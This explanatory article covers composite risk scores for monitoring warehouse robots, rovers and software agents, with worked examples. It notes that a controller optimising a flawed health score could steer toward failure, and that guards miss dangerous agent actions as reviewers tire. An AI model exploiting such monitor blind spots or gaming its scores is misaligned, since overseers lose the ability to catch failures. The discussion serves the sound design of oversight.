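# Composite risk scores for monitoring autonomous robots and software agents

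## What a composite risk score is, with a worked example

A composite risk score is one number that combines several different measurements of a running agent. The agent may be a warehouse robot, a ship, a drone, or a program that acts on a computer without a person approving each step. Its operator uses the score to decide whether to leave the agent alone, slow it down, withdraw some of its permissions, or send for a person. Hospitals and car insurers use similar scores for patients and drivers.

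Operators need such a number because their attention is limited. The Chinese robotaxi company WeRide had 40 vehicles per remote operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, according to *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a report in the Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen. In Saudi Arabia the company still has one operator for every three cars. One person can more or less keep an eye on three cars, but with forty the operator has to decide where to look, a problem that *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes as which agents deserve scrutiny. Some researchers treat this as a scheduling problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites a 2022 model by Dahiya and colleagues that works out which of several semi-autonomous robots the operator should attend to next. Others study the operator. In *Attune*, Zhou (2026) tracked people's gaze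 as they watched several robots and had them explain afterwards why their eyes had moved.

A composite score is cruder than either. A supervisor can use it to rank forty agents and check the highest-risk ones first, or to wait until an agent's score crosses a threshold. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes the wider practice as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour in real time, flags anomalies, and then halts the agent or calls a human. It also warns that badly tuned monitoring can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures, and most difficulties with composite scores are forms of one of these two problems.

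### Live scores and ratings given in advance

Many documents use "risk score" differently, for a rating that somebody assigns once, before deployment, of how much harm an agent could do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes a typical one. An assessor marks the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how reversible its actions are and how sensitive its data is, and the marks place it in one of three tiers. The tier determines which controls the organisation should put in place, and it stays the same until somebody changes the agent or its setting.

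A live score has to change while the agent works. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) shows the problem with using a fixed rating as a live score. It rates seventeen simulated agents at a financial institution, and the one that executes trades gets 35.2 out of a possible 38. Because the rating depends on what the agent is allowed to do, it would stay at 35.2 even during a malfunction. An operator who stopped every agent above a certain rating would keep the most important agents switched off permanently. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore keep the tier separate from a runtime status, which changes when an agent, or another agent that supplies its input, starts to fail.

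Older practice relies heavily on the advance rating. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, point out that rules for financial models assume a model behaves consistently from one periodic review to the next. A system that keeps retraining breaks that assumption. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), a survey of software that reconfigures itself as it runs, finds that designers have traditionally estimated risk at design time and that systems have largely not accounted for it while running. Operators can still reasonably use the advance rating to decide how low to set an agent's alarm threshold or how often a person must check on it.

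### Four signals

A signal is one measured input to the score. Four signals recur in some form in proposals for monitoring robots and software agents, but no published system appears to combine exactly these four.

**Plan deviation** is how far the agent's actual path or sequence of steps differs from the approved one. For a robot, this can be a distance in metres. A software agent has no physical path, so Narayanan and Nagaraj use its written reasoning instead. They convert each run's reasoning into a vector, average the vectors from a set of approved runs, and measure the angle between that average and the average of recent runs. They concede that a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation behind its answer, so the angle is at best a proxy. The score includes deviation because problems in long tasks tend to build up slowly. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*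 (2026) describes robot arms whose risk stays ambiguous at each step until they have drifted far from their intended trajectories.

**Hazard proximity** is how close the agent is, in distance or time, to something it could harm or that could harm it. **Actuator stress** is the current load on motors and joints relative to their rated limits, or the wear accumulated from that load. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a live hazard score for a robot arm that works beside a person. The score uses distance, speed and the direction of the person's head, and the paper lists joint forces and torques as later additions.

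**Time since human review** is the time elapsed since a person last checked the agent's state or approved its course. Unlike the other components, it measures supervision rather than anything directly about the robot. As this time increases, so does the chance that something has gone wrong without anyone noticing, even though the passing time doesn't make the robot itself more dangerous.

### From four readings to one number

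Robot A is a hypothetical warehouse robot, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. It is 0.4 m off its planned path, and its operator tolerates up to 1.0 m. A person is standing 1.5 m away. One of the robot's motors is at 80 °C. A supervisor last looked at the robot 45 minutes ago, and the rules allow up to 60 minutes between checks.

Metres, degrees and minutes do not add up, so the second step after measuring is normalisation, which converts each reading to a common scale, usually 0 to 1. The simplest way is to choose a reading that scores 0 and a reading that scores 1 and draw a straight line between them. For the person, 3 m scores 0 and 0.5 m scores 1, so 1.5 m gives (3 − 1.5) / (3 − 0.5) = 0.6. Each signal then gets a weight, the number that sets how much it counts, and an aggregation rule joins the results. With a weighted sum, the most common rule, the calculation looks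 like this:

| Signal | Reading | Scores 0 at | Scores 1 at | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan deviation | 0.4 m | 0 m | 1.0 m | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 |
| Hazard proximity | 1.5 m | 3 m | 0.5 m | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.210 |
| Actuator stress | 80 °C | 60 °C | 100 °C | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Time since human review | 45 min | 0 min | 60 min | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.150 |
| **Score** | | | | | | **0.555** |

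The last two steps are to compare the score with a threshold and to respond. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.50, Robot A is over it, and the system might halve the robot's speed and move it to the top of a supervisor's screen. If the supervisor then looks at the robot and finds nothing wrong, the review clock resets to zero and the score drops to 0.405, although the robot has not moved and its motor is just as hot.

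Normalisation can greatly change an agent's risk score. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that only reads documents and has 60 read-only tools. A naive formula multiplies impact by autonomy, which gives 2, then adds half a point for each tool, which gives another 30. The total of 32 puts this harmless indexer near the top of the risk list. After they cap the tool count and combine it with the other factors, the agent scores 9.2 and falls in the lowest tier.

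The score also depends on the shape of the line that converts distance into a hazard value. Katranis and colleagues use a curve of adjustable steepness that falls exponentially from the minimum safe distance and drops to zero beyond the robot's reach. If Robot A's designer replaced the straight line with such a curve, starting at 0.5 m and falling by a factor of about 2.7 with each further metre, a person at 1.5 m would score 0.37 instead of 0.6. With everything else unchanged, the total would be 0.47 and no alarm would sound. Capping values at 1 also loses information, because a robot last checked 61 minutes ago gets the same value as one last checked yesterday.

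### Compensation

Robot B is in the next aisle. It is exactly on its path, its motor is cool, and a supervisor has just checked it, but it is 0.5 m from a person, which is the limit. Its hazard value is 1 and its other values are 0, so its weighted sum is 0.35, compared with 0.555 for Robot A. A supervisor working down the list goes to Robot A first, and with a threshold of 0.50, Robot B doesn't raise an alarm.

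Here, good readings on some signals have offset a dangerous reading on another. This property of an aggregation rule is called compensation. In a weighted sum, a signal can add at most its own weight to the score. Hazard proximity has the largest of the four weights, 0.35, so a threshold above 0.35 will never flag a robot whose only problem is imminent contact with a person.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, 2008) is the standard manual on composite scores, though it was written for people who rank countries on things like competitiveness. It explains that the weights in a sum determine how much of a change in one indicator offsets a change in another. People usually intend weights to measure importance, which is not the same thing. Robot A's weights imply a trade-off that its designer may never have written down. Moving 25 cm closer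 to a person worsens the score by 0.035, and a review 10.5 minutes more recent offsets that. This trade-off may be harmless when the robot moves from 3 m to 2.75 m away, but it looks indefensible from 0.75 m to 0.5 m, and the weighted sum treats both moves the same.

Other aggregation rules compensate less.

| Rule | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.555 | 0.35 |
| Worst single value | 0.75 | 1 |
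| One minus the product of (1 − value) | 0.97 | 1 |
| One minus the weighted geometric mean of (1 − value) | 0.57 | 1 |

All three alternatives rank Robot B highest, but they have their own problems. Under the worst-single-value rule, Robot A scores 0.75 because of its review clock, and every robot in the building would reach 1 once an hour if supervisors used their full allowance. A supervisor would see a list of overdue checks with an occasional near-collision among them. The product rule ignores the weights and saturates quickly. Four mild readings of 0.3 already give 0.76, and Robot A's four middling readings give 0.97, which leaves little room to distinguish it from a robot in real danger.

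A weighted sum adds the weighted values, whereas a geometric mean raises each value to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The OECD handbook recommends the geometric mean when only partial compensation is wanted, and Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) note in *Ratings and rankings* that the United Nations adopted it for the Human Development Index in 2010 for that reason. However, higher values are better in a development index and worse in a risk score. A geometric mean of Robot B's danger values would be 0, the lowest possible risk, because three of those values are zero. The mean therefore has to be taken over the safety values, which are one minus each signal, as in the table.

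The remaining option is to keep the sum but handle intolerable cases separately, with hard limits. A hard limit is a bound on one signal that triggers a response whatever the composite score is, such as a rule that the robot stops at 0.5 m. Liu and colleagues do something similar in their advance rating, where a single mark of "high" puts the agent in the top tier however low the other eleven are. In Medda and Gong's *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026), software checks consent, roles, approvals and data quality before the score can permit anything, and a failed check blocks the action. Robots also need to respond quickly. *Physical AI* (2026) states that in an emergency the machine's own protection must act within the required response time and cannot wait for a user's decision. A score that mainly serves to call a supervisor is therefore too slow for stopping a robot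 in the last half metre.

Some compensation is still useful. An idle robot in an empty aisle whose review is ten minutes overdue should probably rank below one that is slightly off course, slightly warm and fairly close to a person, and a weighted sum ranks them in that order.

### Where weights come from, and what they end up doing

Designers get weights from three places, and the most common one for robots and agents is judgement. Katranis and colleagues weight distance and speed at 1 each and the direction of the person's head at 2. Their reason is that they have only one signal about the human and want to offset that, which is an argument about balance and has nothing to do with how often distracted workers get hurt. *LabGuard* (2026), a set of runtime guards for laboratory robots, uses 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 for speed, proximity, chemical hazard and uncertainty, and describes these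 as fixed heuristics. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) gives 0.3 each to an action's risk class and to the staleness of the agent's information, then 0.2 each to conflicts and to competition for resources, all assigned by hand. (Staleness there is the elapsed gap over the allowed gap, with a cap at 1, just like Robot A's review clock.)

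The second way to set the weights is to make them all equal. Most composite indicators do this, according to the OECD handbook, which adds that it can disguise the absence of any statistical or empirical basis. Equal weights are still a choice. The third way is to collect many cases, record which ones ended badly, and use a statistical method to find the weights that best separate those cases from the rest. Only this method could show that a weight is wrong, but it needs a record of harmful events, which a new kind of robot may not have.

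Wherever a signal's weight comes from, it may differ a great deal from the signal's actual influence on the score. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who scores her staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, each weighted one third. Suppose the three are unrelated, but publication scores have seven times the variance of either of the others. Paruolo and colleagues measure influence by the squared correlation between each component and the final score, which is 0.778 for publications and 0.016 each for teaching and administration. The dean thinks she is rewarding all three equally, but she is in effect ranking people by publications.

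Even after the spreads are standardised, a component's influence can differ from its weight if the components are correlated. When teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and publications correlates with neither, the influence of publications falls to 0.227 and that of the other two rises to 0.657 each. This happens in real indices. The 2009 Human Development Index had weights ranging from 0.11 to 0.33, yet Paruolo and colleagues found its four components about equally influential, and they called weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In a 2008 university league table, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 0.20 but an actual share of influence of 0.09. They also show that a designer cannot always fix this by choosing better weights, because with some patterns of correlation no set of positive weights produces the intended influence.

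The same thing can happen to a robot. Suppose supervisors check it exactly once an hour, so the review signal climbs evenly from 0 to 1 and then resets. People come near the robot only 5% of the time, and the hazard signal is 0.6 when they do and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is about 0.29 for the review signal and 0.13 for the hazard signal. Multiplied by their weights, these come to 0.058 and 0.046. Over a shift, the review signal therefore moves the score more than the hazard signal does, even though its weight is only a little more than half as large. The signals will not be independent either. A robot that swerves around a pedestrian is off its path and close to a person at once, so one event feeds two signals with a combined weight of 0.65. The OECD handbook calls this double counting, but warns that correlated indicators may still capture different things and that a designer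 should not remove one because of correlation alone.

The country-ranking literature applies only partly to safety monitoring, because its methods measure which component explains the differences across all the units in the table. In a safety monitor, the few minutes near the threshold matter most. A signal that stays at zero all week and then determines the one important alarm is useful, even though it has little influence by Paruolo's measure. The sensible check is probably to run the measure twice, once on ordinary operation and once on recorded or staged near-misses.

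### Why 0.555 is not a probability

A composite risk score is an index that ranks situations and can be compared with a threshold to trigger an alarm. Although it lies between 0 and 1, it is not a probability, so Robot A's score of 0.555 does not mean it has a 55.5% chance of hurting someone. If we squared every score and the threshold, Robot A's score would become 0.308, Robot B's 0.123 and the threshold 0.25. Every ranking and alarm would stay the same, because they depend only on which values are larger.

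Medda and Gong's score helps decide when an agent in home dementia care should bring in a professional. It adds up the likelihood of a problem, the potential harm, the remaining uncertainty and the departure from the person's routine, with coefficients that each care service sets. They call the result "a routing and escalation index, not a probability of disease". The sum can hardly be a probability, since it includes the size of the harm as well as the likelihood of a problem. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), whose test cases include a warehouse robot with a hard stopping deadline, similarly cautions that its scores are for comparison and do not estimate losses in money or physical damage.

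The product rule's score is the easiest to mistake for a probability, because its formula comes from probability theory. If four independent accidents had chances of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.75, the chance of at least one happening would be 0.97. But the 0.6 in this example is the position of 1.5 m on a scale between two distances that somebody picked, not the chance of an accident. Turning any of these scores into a probability would require calibration, which means comparing the scores with how often harm actually followed.

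### False alarms and missed events

A threshold can cause a false alarm, which is a response to a safe agent, or a missed event, which is a dangerous event that draws no response. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, defines rates for both errors for a guard that scores coding agents' proposed actions from 0 to 100. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe actions that the guard sends to a human, and the missed-danger rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through.

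Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but also raises more false alarms. At 0.50, the warehouse system misses Robot B. A threshold of 0.35 catches it, but Robot A scores 0.405 even in the minute after a supervisor has checked it, so its alarm would continue after the supervisor had found it safe. Even a low false alarm rate can produce many alarms. If a system scores 40 safe robots once a minute and raises a false alarm on 1% of the scores, the supervisor gets 24 false alarms an hour. The number of real alarms mixed in with these depends on the base rate, which is how often danger occurs.

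False alarms and missed dangers are seldom equally harmful. Turan assigns a penalty of 1 to a false alarm, 5 to letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 to letting through one that the guard should have blocked. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, which Turan labelled alone, the policy with the lowest penalty sent nearly every action to the human. Eliminating missed dangers required a false-alarm rate of about 100%.

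That would be acceptable if the human reviewer never tired. Turan also simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. In that simulation, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard escalated everything, and 42% got through when it escalated 64% of actions. Both figures are high because the guard was weak on these cases. The fatigue curve is an assumption that nobody has fitted to real reviewers, but if it holds, then past some point each extra alarm leaves the reviewer with too little attention for a later one.

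Missed events get less notice because nobody receives an alert about them. *CURA* (2026) adds up risk over the course of a task for agents that operate a computer. At one of its certified thresholds, 42.3% of failed runs set off the alarm, so it missed the other 57.7%. Its task-level risk estimate was more useful for ranking runs. A supervisor who reviewed only the riskiest fifth would have found 52% of the failures, compared with about 20% if they had picked the same number of runs at random.

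Narayanan and Nagaraj try to ease this trade-off with two thresholds. If an agent's reasoning drifts past the lower one, a person reviews a sample of its recent work while the agent keeps running. If the drift exceeds 1.5 times the lower threshold, or the agent stays flagged for too long, the system takes it offline. Most false alarms lead only to the review. They set the lower threshold by repeatedly resampling the approved runs so that it flags a chosen share of healthy periods, 5% for agents in the top tier. In their simulation, a common shortcut for setting the threshold, splitting the approved runs in half and comparing the halves, flagged roughly 90% of the healthy agents in that tier.

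## A mobile robot that scores its own health

A wheeled robot searching a collapsed building is usually out of its operator's sight, and a small problem, such as a slipping wheel or a noisy laser scanner, can end the mission if not dealt with. In *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022) present a score that such a robot computes about itself as it drives, so that it can ask for help or start a recovery routine. They took the idea from hospital triage, in which staff combine a patient's pulse, temperature and other vital signs into one number. The robot similarly combines five measurements, called its "vitals", into a number called its "health".

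The health score measures the robot's ability to continue its task. None of the vitals measures the distance to a person or the time since a supervisor last checked the robot, so a robot driving quickly towards a bystander could still get a perfect score. The health score covers two of the four signals in Robot A's score, plan deviation directly and actuator stress only through its effects, but not the other two.

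### The five vitals

Ramesh and colleagues call a robot "suffering" when something is badly impairing its performance. They convert each vital into a "probability of suffering" between 0 and 1, using a separate curve for each. Their published constants give these values:

| Vital | What the robot measures | A low value | A high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Similarity between its recent movement and a steady approach to the goal, from −1 to 1 | 0.06 at 0.3 | 0.71 at −0.3 |
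| Jerk | Rate of change of vertical acceleration | 0.00 at 0 | 0.15 at 0.5 |
| Localisation error | Seconds for which the gap between two estimates of its position has kept changing | 0 at 0 s | 1 at 5 s |
| Velocity | Seconds spent almost motionless, or at or above top speed | 0.02 at 0 s | 0.90 at 4 s |
| Laser noise | Variance of the noise in its laser scanner's readings | 0.18 at 0.7 | 0.88 at 1.4 |

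The localisation vital detects when a robot's wheels are spinning but the robot isn't moving. Only the wheel sensors register movement, so the position estimate based on them diverges from the one based on the other sensors.

The velocity curve is easy to work out by hand. The robot counts the seconds, t, for which its speed has stayed below 0.01 m/s or above 1 m/s, the top speed of the Clearpath Husky, the rugged four-wheeled robot in the experiments. The probability of suffering is then

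p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (t − 2.5)))

After four seconds at a standstill, the exponent is −1.5 × 1.5 = −2.25. Since e^(−2.25) is 0.105, p is 1/1.105, or 0.90. The value of p is 0.10 after one second, 0.32 after two and 0.68 after three. Ramesh and colleagues observed that a robot operating normally generally pauses for less than three or four seconds, so a pause near the top of the normal range already counts as probable suffering.

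*Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, a shorter paper by Ramesh, Chiou and Stolkin with the same main title, had required that a vital correlate consistently with failure or faulty behaviour. The 2022 curves have weaker support, because the team drew them from preliminary experiments and experience with several robots rather than fitting them to a record of failures. The "probability" is therefore a normalised value, like Robot A's 0.6 for hazard proximity, and nobody has calibrated it.

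The jerk curve's designers found that jerks of about 0.5 radians (an odd unit, since radians measure angles) or more might tip the robot over, and they chose constants meant to bring p close to 1 at that point. But the printed constants give 0.15 there, and p doesn't reach 0.9 until the jerk is about 1.9. If the robot ran with these constants, the curve's warning of a fall added almost nothing to the score.

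### Progress as a measure of plan deviation

The progress vital measures plan deviation without a stored path. The robot tracks its straight-line distance to the goal and compares recent changes in that distance with those of a robot approaching at a steady speed. The progress vital would rise if a robot got stuck exactly on its planned path, whereas Robot A's measure, distance from the planned path, would stay at zero. However, the progress vital would miss a robot taking a short cut through a forbidden area, because the robot would still be approaching the goal quickly.

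Planned detours are also a problem, because a robot going round a wall moves away from its goal for a while and its probability of suffering climbs. Ramesh and colleagues chose straight-line distance because it assumes very little about the task or the map, and they suggest using the remaining path length for more sophisticated uses. Braun, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *Model Predictive Control of the Degree of Automation Optimizing Robot Health*, measured progress towards the next waypoint instead, which removes most of the difficulty if the waypoints are close together.

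### From five values to one score

The 2022 method's formula allows a separate weight for each vital, but Ramesh and colleagues set every weight to 1, so the pooled p is a plain average. They left the comparison with products and context-dependent weights to later work.

The next step turns p into health:

H = the sum of p × ln p over the time steps in a window

The expression comes from information entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. Ramesh and colleagues reasoned that entropy is low while a robot operates normally and rises when trouble starts. They reversed its sign so that a healthy robot scores high. The best score is 0, and all others are negative.

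A plain average lets good vitals largely offset a bad one, because one vital out of five can raise p by at most 0.2. The entropy step partly corrects this, since the curve is very steep near zero. If one vital of a healthy robot goes to its maximum and raises p from 0.05 to 0.25, the health for that time step falls from −0.15 to −0.35, close to the lowest possible value of −0.37.

### Two experiments

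In the first experiment, a simulated Husky drove itself from one point to another. Ramesh and colleagues covered 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the arena with rough ground, added one of three levels of noise to the laser scanner for seven seconds, or did both. They ran 15 trials in each of ten conditions. Without noise or rough ground, the robot took 40 seconds on average and its average health was −0.7. With both, average health was between −1.22 and −1.484. Average health and completion time had a rank correlation of ρ = −0.93, where −1 would mean that every slower run had lower health.

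The second experiment used a real Husky at three levels of difficulty, with 14 trials at each. This robot had no sensor for jerk, so its health score was based on four vitals. The team left out rough ground because they feared the robot would tip over, and used obstacles, a loose tile wrapped in high-friction rubber, and five seconds of artificial laser noise. The correlation was weaker, at ρ = −0.77. The robot failed to finish two runs at the second level and three at the third, each time after it lost track of its position on the tile and could not find a clear path.

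Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the score is about as accurate as completion time and has the advantage that the robot can compute it while driving. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. Two of the vitals, progress and velocity, measure slowness directly. A robot that stands still for ten seconds lowers its health and also arrives about ten seconds later, so the two numbers would move together even if the score gave no useful warning. The experimenters also varied the same things that the vitals detect. A more informative test would be whether health separates good runs from bad ones within a single condition. On the real robot, the second and third levels produced similar ranges of health.

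An average over a whole run also mixes readings from before, during and after the trouble, so it cannot show whether health fell before the robot got stuck or only afterwards. An operator gets advance warning only if it fell before. The localisation and velocity vitals count seconds in which something has already gone wrong, so much of the fall probably comes after the event. Ramesh and colleagues plot health over time, and at the second level it drops sharply around the 50-second mark, when the robot met the rubber tile. This is good evidence that the score reacts to trouble, but they did not measure how much warning it gives before a failure.

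They also noticed that health fell below −1.4 when the robot got stuck, and suggested that a simple threshold could trigger a recovery routine or call an operator. The −1.4 figure comes from the same runs it would be used to predict. Nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate without a count of the successful runs in which health also fell below −1.4, and five failures in 42 runs are too few for a reliable estimate of how often the threshold would miss an event. Some of the robots that got stuck freed themselves. Even at the easiest level, health dipped for about ten seconds because the robot had slowed down, as it should, to plan a way around some obstacles.

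### A score that improves as failure becomes certain

More fundamentally, the formula gives a robot in worse condition a better score once p passes about 0.37. The value of p × ln p is 0 when p is 0, falls to a minimum of −0.37 when p is about 0.37, and rises back to 0 as p approaches 1. With five equally weighted vitals, p reaches that point when roughly two of them are at their maximum.

Three hypothetical cases use the published curves and the four vitals of the real Husky. The first robot is driving normally. The second has stood still for six seconds because it cannot find a path. The third has been driving directly away from its goal at top speed for six seconds, with a growing position error and a very noisy scanner.

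| Robot | Progress | Localisation | Velocity | Laser noise | Pooled p | p × ln p | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving normally | 0.00 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.95 |
| Halted, no path | 0.29 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.37 | −0.37 | 0.63 |
| Runaway | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The runaway is the healthiest of the three by the 2022 formula, so an operator who ranked a fleet by this score would attend to it last.

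The table may also explain why the experiments did not expose the fault. The halted robot, which resembles the real failures on the rubber tile, lies almost exactly at the bottom of the curve. The score works correctly up to that point, and few of the test conditions can have raised all the vitals together for long. The reported health values, such as −0.7 and −1.4, are lower than any single time step can produce, so they must be sums over several steps. Summing doesn't remove the fault, because each step has it.

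The formula in the preprint by Ramesh and colleagues appears unchanged in the journal article, so peer review did not correct it. The team released its code under an open licence. Anyone who reuses the code should first check what it returns when every vital is close to 1.

A later version of the score avoids the problem. Braun and colleagues define health as 1 − p, added up continuously over the last few seconds. This puts the three robots in the right order, as the final column of the table shows. They say they made the change because the entropy version caused "a very dynamic value trend", which fits its steepness near zero. They don't mention the reversal. The new score reacts slowly by design. After a sudden failure, it takes the whole length of the window to reach its lowest value, because until then the window still includes time before the failure.

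### Actuator stress

None of the five vitals measures the load on the robot's motors. A failing motor affects the score only after it slows the robot down, makes it run too fast or pushes it off course. By then the motor may already have damage that an earlier warning could have prevented.

Current, torque and temperature, each divided by the manufacturer's limit, describe a motor's load at a given moment. In an ordinary direct-current motor, torque is roughly proportional to current, but the heat produced in the windings grows with the square of the current, so a motor at 1.5 times its rated current produces 2.25 times the heat. Manufacturers therefore often state one limit for continuous running and a higher one for short bursts. Temperature lags behind current and torque, so the motor of a jammed wheel can draw its maximum current while still cool, and a motor that has just stopped can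 still be hot. A designer who wants a single value for momentary stress should probably use the highest of the three ratios, because a low motor temperature does not protect a gear from excessive torque.

Accumulated wear needs a separate calculation. Gear teeth and shafts can crack after many repetitions of a load that is far too small to break them once. Engineers often estimate this with Miner's rule, which divides the number of load cycles a part has been through by the number that would break it at that load, and adds up the fractions for all the loads. Suppose a joint would last 10 million cycles at normal load, 200,000 at heavy load and 5,000 at overload, and that it has been through 2 million, 60,000 and 1,000 of these. The damage sum is

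2,000,000/10,000,000 + 60,000/200,000 + 1,000/5,000 = 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7

The rule predicts failure at a sum of 1. In this example, a thousand overloads have done as much damage as two million normal cycles. The prediction is rough, since real parts fail at sums well below and well above 1, and the rule ignores the order of the loads.

Momentary overload belongs in a live score because the robot can respond by slowing down. The damage sum is poorly suited to a live score because it doesn't fall until somebody replaces the part. In Robot A's score, where actuator stress has a weight of 0.15, a damage sum of 0.7 would add 0.105 to every reading, and a supervisor could do nothing about it during the shift. An operator could instead use the sum to schedule maintenance or to lower the load at which the momentary signal reaches 1.

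The closest thing to an actuator vital in this line of work comes from planetary rovers, which nobody can repair after launch. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (Swinton, McGookin and Thomson, 2024) describes two failures on Mars. Damage to a motor circuit left the rover Spirit dragging one wheel for the rest of its mission, and Opportunity lost the steering actuator on its front right wheel. The paper's own rover, which exists only in simulation, has four vitals: forward acceleration, progress towards the target, change of heading, and change in the voltage that the controller sends to the motors. The voltage is useful because the controller automatically compensates for a dragging wheel or a stiff motor, so a sudden change in its commands can reveal a fault that shows only partly in the rover's movement.

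Swinton and colleagues run a fault-free model of the rover alongside the simulated one and compare their headings and speeds. Health adjusts how large a difference the system tolerates, rather than triggering an alarm directly. The team tested a 10° gyroscope error and a dead front left motor, each on a straight and a winding path across terrain from Jezero crater. Health dropped when each fault began, and the system detected both. On the winding path, health also dropped a great deal when the faulty rover reached its waypoints later than the model did, and Swinton and colleagues concede that the method needs to handle planned turns better.

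The voltage vital is an incomplete measure of stress, though, because it responds to changes in voltage and not to its level. If one wheel stiffens and the controller settles on a new, higher voltage, the vital returns to normal while the motors keep working harder. Swinton and colleagues consider this return to normal an advantage, because a rover that has compensated for a fault can continue without help and a false alarm would waste time. That is reasonable over a few minutes, but over months the vital would miss extra load that a damage sum would record.

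The rover's health formula has a version of the earlier flaw. It computes health as 1 minus the full entropy of two outcomes, faulty and not faulty. Entropy is highest when the two are equally likely and low when either is nearly certain, so a rover with a 5% probability of degraded performance gets the same score, 0.71, as one with a 95% probability.

### Showing the score to operators

The 2022 experiments had no human operator. *Robot Health Indicator* (Ramesh, Englund and colleagues, 2023) displayed the score to operators as a coloured bar, like a character's health in a video game. The team rescaled health to run from 0 to 1 and used preliminary experiments to set the bar's colours: green above 0.7, amber from 0.5 to 0.7 and red below 0.5. Eight people supervised a simulated Husky, once with the bar and once without, and could switch between autonomous driving and a joystick. A second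 task, comparing pairs of rotated shapes on another screen, kept them busy at the same time.

With the bar, people drove manually for 65% of the time that the robot was unhealthy (below 0.7), compared with 45% without it. They did not finish sooner (174 seconds against 175), and their accuracy on the shapes fell from 95% to 90%, probably because they had one more thing to watch. The robot was unhealthy for 62% of the run with the bar and 78% without it. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this difference to the operators' interventions, but it was not statistically significant. Each version of the interface also had its own arena, so the ground may account for some of the difference. It is unclear whether people used manual control more overall, because Ramesh and colleagues report no significant difference in the text but list 49% against 40% in the results table, with a p-value of 0.00.

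The 62% and 78% may be the study's most useful numbers for choosing a threshold. An alarm set at 0.7 would have been on for most of the average run, although the arenas were deliberately difficult. Three of the eight participants felt the colours sometimes failed to match the robot's condition, and one said amber was confusing because it didn't indicate what to do.

### Using the score to switch control

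Braun and colleagues went further and let a controller maximise health. Their simulated system predicts the next four seconds under different divisions of control between a human operator and the robot's own software, then picks the division with the highest predicted health. *Model Predictive Degree of Automation Regulation for Mobile Robots* (Braun, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) tests a simpler version that keeps the division fixed throughout each prediction. In both studies the controller gave control to the human where the software was impaired and to the software where the human was distracted. Slower progress towards the waypoint also let it handle a software malfunction that none of the environmental vitals could detect. Both simulations used models of the human operator, and the controller in the four-second version had perfect information about the whole system.

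The change of formula matters much more when a controller acts on the score than when a display shows it. Under the 2022 version, p = 0 and p = 1 are equally good, so a controller could have raised its score by steering towards certain failure. Even the corrected score rewards some questionable driving. At one point the modelled human would have made a wide detour round a patch of bumpy ground. The controller took a shorter detour that only just missed the bumps, because this improved progress and a wider safety margin would not have improved the jerk vital.

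In *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023) tested a related controller with a simulated robot and obtained usable data from 14 participants. For each area of the arena, the controller looked up the average health of earlier simulated robots under similar conditions instead of using live health readings. The experimenters had coded in advance which average applied to each area. They compared the controller with an existing system that switches control when the robot's progress falls short of what an expert would achieve.

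Participants disagreed with the health-based controller less often, overriding a switch an average of 2.2 times per run, compared with 6.4 for the older system. Nine of the 14 preferred the new one. Average health was slightly higher, at 3.59 against 3.51 on the new positive scale, and the run took about seven seconds longer, but neither difference was significant. Participants also took longer to answer questions about the rotated shapes, 10.4 seconds instead of 7.9, probably because they spent more time driving. The one participant who preferred the older system found its silly mistakes easy to spot and correct, and worried that the new one "may make smarter mistakes that are harder to detect".

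The most recent work applies the score to several robots at once, which is closer to the problem of one supervisor overseeing forty machines. Ramesh's doctoral thesis, *Robot triage and variable autonomy for Human-Robot teaming* (2025), describes an interface that uses multisensory cues to direct an operator to the robots that need help. In experiments with human participants, the interface improved task performance and reduced the "aggregate risk of robot failure" without adding to the operator's workload. The health-bar study based the same phrase on how operators handled a robot with low health, not on a count of failures, so a lower aggregate risk may not mean that fewer robots broke down.

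## Robots near people and chemicals: scoring closeness to a hazard

The health scores in the last section don't account for nearby people, but for an arm that hands people objects, closeness is the main danger. Kulić and Croft developed a "danger index" for such arms at the University of British Columbia in the mid-2000s and describe it in *Safe motion planning for human-robot interaction*. The full index combines the distance between the arm and the person, their relative speed, and the arm's inertia, which is its resistance to speeding up or slowing down. Distance mostly affects how likely a collision is, inertia affects how hard the impact would be, and speed affects both.

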